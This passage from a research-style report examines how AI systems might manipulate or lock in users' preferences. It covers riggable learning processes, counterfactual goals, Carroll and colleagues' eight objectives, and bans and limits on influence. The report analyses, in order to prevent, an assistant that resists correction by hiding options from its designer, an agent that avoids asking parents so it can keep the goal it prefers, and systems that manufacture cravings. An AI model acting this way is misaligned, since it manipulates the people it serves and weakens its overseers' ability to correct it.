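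A single agent that maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights has no reason to help either side. It judges a future recalculation by its current scale, and by that scale, changing to a different one can't improve its later choices. At p = 0.5 and k = 5, lentils score 28 and the chicken campaign scores 25. If offering foie gras would cause the assistant to run the campaign later, the assistant expects to lose three points, so it avoids offering foie gras.

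The same reasoning makes the assistant resist good corrections. At k = 1, the campaign scores 45 and lentils score 8. If the designer plans to raise k to 5 after discovering that the campaign is possible, the assistant stands to lose 37 points. It could avoid the loss by keeping manipulation off the list of options the designer uses to set the scale. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. They conclude that designers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance to avoid this.

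## Fixing which preferences count

Rescaling changes how much a manufactured craving counts. A designer can instead stop the craving from counting at all by basing P on preferences the assistant can't change.

### Scoring the campaign by present tastes

In the four-option example, the fried-chicken campaign scored 100 on P because the household judged the chicken after coming to crave it. If P instead used the household's initial tastes, the chicken would be worth only 3. These and later figures are this report's own unless a source is named.

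| Option | P, later tastes | P, initial tastes | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S: serve curry | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| T: serve lentils | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| M: campaign, then serve chicken | 100 | 3 | −10 |

The campaign now scores lower than the lentils on both components, so the assistant rejects it at every p from 0 to 1 and every positive k. When the craving counted toward P, no fixed k could make the assistant reject the campaign at every p.

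The choice between the honest dinners still depends on the scale. The assistant prefers curry to lentils if the odds on P exceed k/2, which at k = 1 means a p above 1/3. Under narrow range normalization, the campaign affects this choice even though the assistant would no longer choose the campaign itself. Including it among the options doubles R's range and leaves P's unchanged, so k falls to 0.5 and the assistant serves curry at any p above 0.2. To prevent this, one can delete options that are worse than an alternative on both components before setting the scale.

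Scoring P by people's initial tastes also removes most of the incentive to make them want what R recommends. Persuading people to want meal B and then delivering it scored 0.95 when P used their new tastes. It scores only 0.47 if P keeps using their original tastes, well below the 0.76 for delivering meal A without persuasion. But the assistant can still gain from a campaign that raises the score on R, as the lentil campaign did by getting the family to eat less meat at restaurants.

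### Locking in early preferences

Initial preferences can go out of date. Suppose the household stops liking curry for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and now scores it at 2 and lentils at 10. Lentils also score higher on R. At p = 0.5 and k = 1, an assistant that uses the original scores still gives curry 9 points and lentils 8, so it keeps serving curry even though lentils are better according to both R and the household's current tastes.

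In a more active form of this problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, the system works to keep a person as they were. In one of their examples, a designer trains a therapy chatbot on the current preferences of a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot is then likely to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because by then he may repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

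They also describe a cooking game in which a player enjoys delivering finished dishes and a robot helps. Each onion the player puts in a pot makes them like handling onions more. A robot that optimizes the player's initial preferences would block the player from ever picking up an onion, even when picking one up would raise the score, because a player who liked onions would deliver fewer dishes.

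Optimizing early preferences can also give a system a reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike it once he lived as one. He isn't pursuing poetry, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. An assistant that optimizes his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates each step at −10. The assistant gains nothing from his change in preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

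### What people would have wanted anyway

A designer can let preferences develop without letting the system steer them. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. Their solution is to make the instruction refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it can't learn from that message what would otherwise have been there.

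To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy, a fixed way of behaving that the agent need not follow. For each way the world might be, μ, the probability of a goal G is then

P(G | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) · P(G | h)

Here h is a complete run, and the sum covers every run that the default policy could produce. The agent works out what the learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed the default policy. The agent may not know which world it is in, and it can act to find out, but its actions don't change the goal that belongs to a given world. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable.

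This is a stronger condition than being unriggable, and it would stop the chess player who swapped goals to lose on purpose. If the default is not to swap the goals, the coin alone determines which side the agent should want to win, so swapping achieves nothing.

For the meal assistant, the default could be to leave the household to its usual shopping. If the household's tastes would have stayed the same, the campaign scores 3, as it does on initial preferences. Suppose instead that a chicken shop is about to open next door and the household would come to rate fried chicken at 40 even without the campaign. At k = 1 the assistant then serves chicken if p is above 0.375, but has no reason to campaign for it.

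### Agents that choose whom to ask

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on the example of the child who asks a parent for career advice, using a 4-by-3 grid. Money lies one square north of the starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. The money gives a reward of 10 under the banker goal, the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor goal, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both.

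The steerable agent gives the two goals equal weight until it first asks a parent, then adopts the goal that parent names. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if it followed its default policy of walking straight to her. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup and treated the mother's answer as the correct goal.

| What the parents would say | What the steerable agent learns to do | Its score by its own goal | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
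|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, equally likely to be either | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

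In the first setup, the steerable agent has already learned in training that the mother will answer "banker" if asked. But the banker goal gets full weight only after she answers, so the agent takes a four-turn detour to ask her. The counterfactual agent goes directly to the money.

When both parents would say "doctor", the steerable agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, it values the money at 5, half of 10, whereas an answer would leave it with a goal worth at most 1. It scores 4.9 by its own calculation, but under the correct goal it has only used up a turn.

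The third setup is unriggable, but the steerable agent still makes mistakes because it asks the father, who is closer. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent then collects the wrong item and scores −0.3. In the last setup the parents always agree, so it doesn't matter whom the agent asks, and both agents learn the same behaviour.

These results depend on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answers were used for scoring, the steerable agent in the third setup would score 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 2.25. The experiments therefore support the claim that a counterfactual agent doesn't tamper with its target, but they don't show which target a designer should choose. The designer now makes that decision by choosing the default policy.

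The grid world also leaves out the hardest practical step, which is estimating what people would have come to want without the assistant. A meal assistant would have to infer this from the behaviour of a household it has already influenced. A designer could leave some households without an assistant and use their tastes as an estimate, if the two groups were otherwise alike. Armstrong and colleagues add that even a goal like "ask a parent" requires precise definitions of "asking" and "parent", which nobody knows how to give a machine in full.

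### Eight ways to count changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that can influence the person it serves. The table shows what the system should do under each one in Derek's case and in two earlier examples, Bob with his conspiracy theories and Diana with her AI trainer.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
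| Final | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry | Nudge her |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
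| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

Under the final objective, the system encourages Derek until the last step and then stops. Stopping apparently turns him back into the man who dreams of being a poet, and that man approves of the whole run.

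The natural-shifts objective closely resembles the counterfactual construction with doing nothing as the default. A system optimizing it leaves Bob alone, but also recommends clickbait to a user who would otherwise have read news. Someone who has never been served clickbait still finds it attractive, and the user's later disillusionment doesn't count. Counterfactual preferences are safe from manipulation partly because they exclude everything people learn from dealing with the system, including what they learn about its faults. The system also gets no credit for helping someone's preferences improve beyond what would have happened anyway.

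ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, permits influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one to which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. The natural Bob objects to exposure and the tired Diana objects to nudges, so the system does nothing in both cases. Inaction always passes the test, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to select it often in practice.

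The rule can also be too permissive if inaction is a poor alternative. Suppose the meal assistant considers only the present household and the one that craves chicken, and both score doing nothing at 0, curry at 10 and lentils at 6. The campaign scores 3 for the present household and 100 for the later one, so it passes because both prefer it to inaction. The rule doesn't determine whether to choose the curry or the campaign, because each version of the household prefers a different one. If R also had to approve, its score of −10 would exclude the campaign, just as R's delegates could veto it in the bargain where failure meant doing nothing.

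Carroll and colleagues judge all eight objectives either too permissive or too cautious to be useful. Their examples are tiny, and each proves only that an objective can fail, not how often it would. They acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement about which influence is undesirable. But they gave the system full knowledge of everyone's preferences and how those preferences change, so better measurement alone would not remove the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences should count.

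Other researchers face the same choice in systems that learn from human feedback. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers moral preferences that change over time. It favours the later ones if they are better formed, and suggests disregarding a change if people had stopped considering all the information in front of them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises the question for AI companions, which could satisfy a user's immediate wants or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. In both cases, whether a preference should count depends on how the person came to have it as well as when.

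### A ban outside the sum

A designer can also leave P and R unchanged and forbid manipulation separately. The assistant first removes every manipulative option, then chooses the remaining option with the highest weighted sum.

A ban has no score to rescale, so it avoids the ceiling that range normalization puts on penalties and holds even at p = 1. Unlike the large penalty, it also doesn't skew the choice among the honest dinners. With the campaign excluded, range normalization sets k at 1, and the assistant serves curry at any p above 1/3. When R scored the campaign at −1,000, the assistant served curry at any p above 0.05.

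The assistant has to apply the ban before it sets the scale. If it measures the ranges while the campaign is still an option and removes the campaign afterwards, k is 5 and the assistant serves curry only if p is above 0.71.

In a moral parliament, a ban also prevents R's delegates from accepting the campaign in exchange for free-range eggs. If the campaign is never on the agenda, the best remaining package at p = 0.5 is curry with free-range eggs, and P's delegates gain nothing by threatening to order foie gras unless R's delegates accept the campaign.

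The drawback of the ban is that the assistant sometimes rejects an option that both components rank first, such as the campaign for lentils. This violates the weak Pareto principle if P and R are the only relevant values. A designer who adopts the ban has to believe that people's control over their own tastes matters in a way neither component represents.

A ban on every small risk of changing someone's tastes could, like an infinite penalty, rule out the whole menu. The designer therefore has to tolerate some risk, but within that limit the assistant again chooses by the weighted sum. Suppose the designer accepts up to 50 manipulated households in every 1,000, because no monitoring is perfect. If P is based on later tastes, then at p = 0.5 and k = 1 a campaign scores 45 and the curry 9, so the assistant runs all 50 campaigns. If P is based on initial tastes, the campaign scores −3.5 and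 the assistant runs none. A ban therefore works better when the designer also fixes which preferences count.

Of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives, the constrained real-time objective is the closest to a ban on all influence. It lets the system serve the person's preferences at each moment, but only if those preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy was to do nothing. A ban on all influence also blocks teaching and good advice, so a useful ban has to single out manipulation.

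### What the ban should cover

Designers have no agreed definition of manipulation to use. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) finds that the meaning varies by field. In medicine it may mean undermining a patient's consent through deception, while in law it may mean inducing someone to do something they did not originally intend. Under the legal definition, almost any successful recommendation from the meal assistant would count as manipulation.

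Many definitions of manipulation are based on how the influence works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. But according to the report, researchers still debate how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

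Another common test for manipulation is whether the influence bypasses reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this test is both too narrow and too broad. It correctly covers an AI that guilt-trips someone into donating to charity, but it misses peer pressure and charm, which don't seem to bypass reason. It also wrongly covers testimony, since people often believe what others tell them without consciously weighing it. An assistant banned from bypassing reason could charm the household into wanting fried chicken, but it might not be allowed to mention that the curry is good today.

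*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. Under this definition, an assistant could argue honestly for lentils but could not invent health scares to promote them. However, "deliberately" is hard to apply to a trained system. An assistant may have learned to praise chicken for weeks because that raised its score in training, without any clear intention. Carroll and colleagues avoid the question of intention by counting any departure from how preferences would otherwise have developed, even an accidental one. That is easier to state mathematically, but it doesn't distinguish good teaching from propaganda.

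Whatever kinds of influence the designer bans, the assistant still gains from those the ban narrowly misses. If the ban covers false claims and P counts later tastes, the highest-scoring plan is the most effective campaign to shape those tastes without false claims.

### Limits on how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* develops the idea of rules outside the objective. The system maximizes an estimate of a person's well-being over time, but only within limits on how it may change that person. Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences and propose five. The system should avoid setting short-term wants against deeper values, produce a course of events that people endorse in retrospect, limit its influence, avoid making factual errors worse, and preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want.

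The limit on influence bears most directly on manipulation. At each step t, it compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two, the system must satisfy

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

B is a budget for the whole period, and δ is the most that preferences may differ from the baseline at any one time.

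The choice of numbers can change which influences are allowed. Suppose a craving moves the household 10 units from the baseline and fades after five days, while a cooking course moves it 1 unit for good. Over 100 days, the craving uses 50 units of the budget and the course uses 100. A budget of 60 would allow the craving and forbid the course, unless δ was below 10. The formula also compares only expected preferences, so it may register no influence when a policy is equally likely to push someone far in either of two opposite directions, because the average may not move.

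Two of the other limits offer little protection against a successful campaign. The rule on retrospective endorsement uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so a household that has come to love fried chicken would approve of the campaign. The rule on factual errors doesn't apply to a campaign that creates a craving without making false claims.

Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure the distances, how large the tolerances should be and which baseline to use. For an educational system, they suggest that the baseline could be a human tutor instead of no intervention. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve harm, as with addiction or discrimination. If the household was already addicted to cigarettes when the assistant arrived, a tight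 limit around that baseline would restrict helping its members quit as much as selling them more cigarettes.
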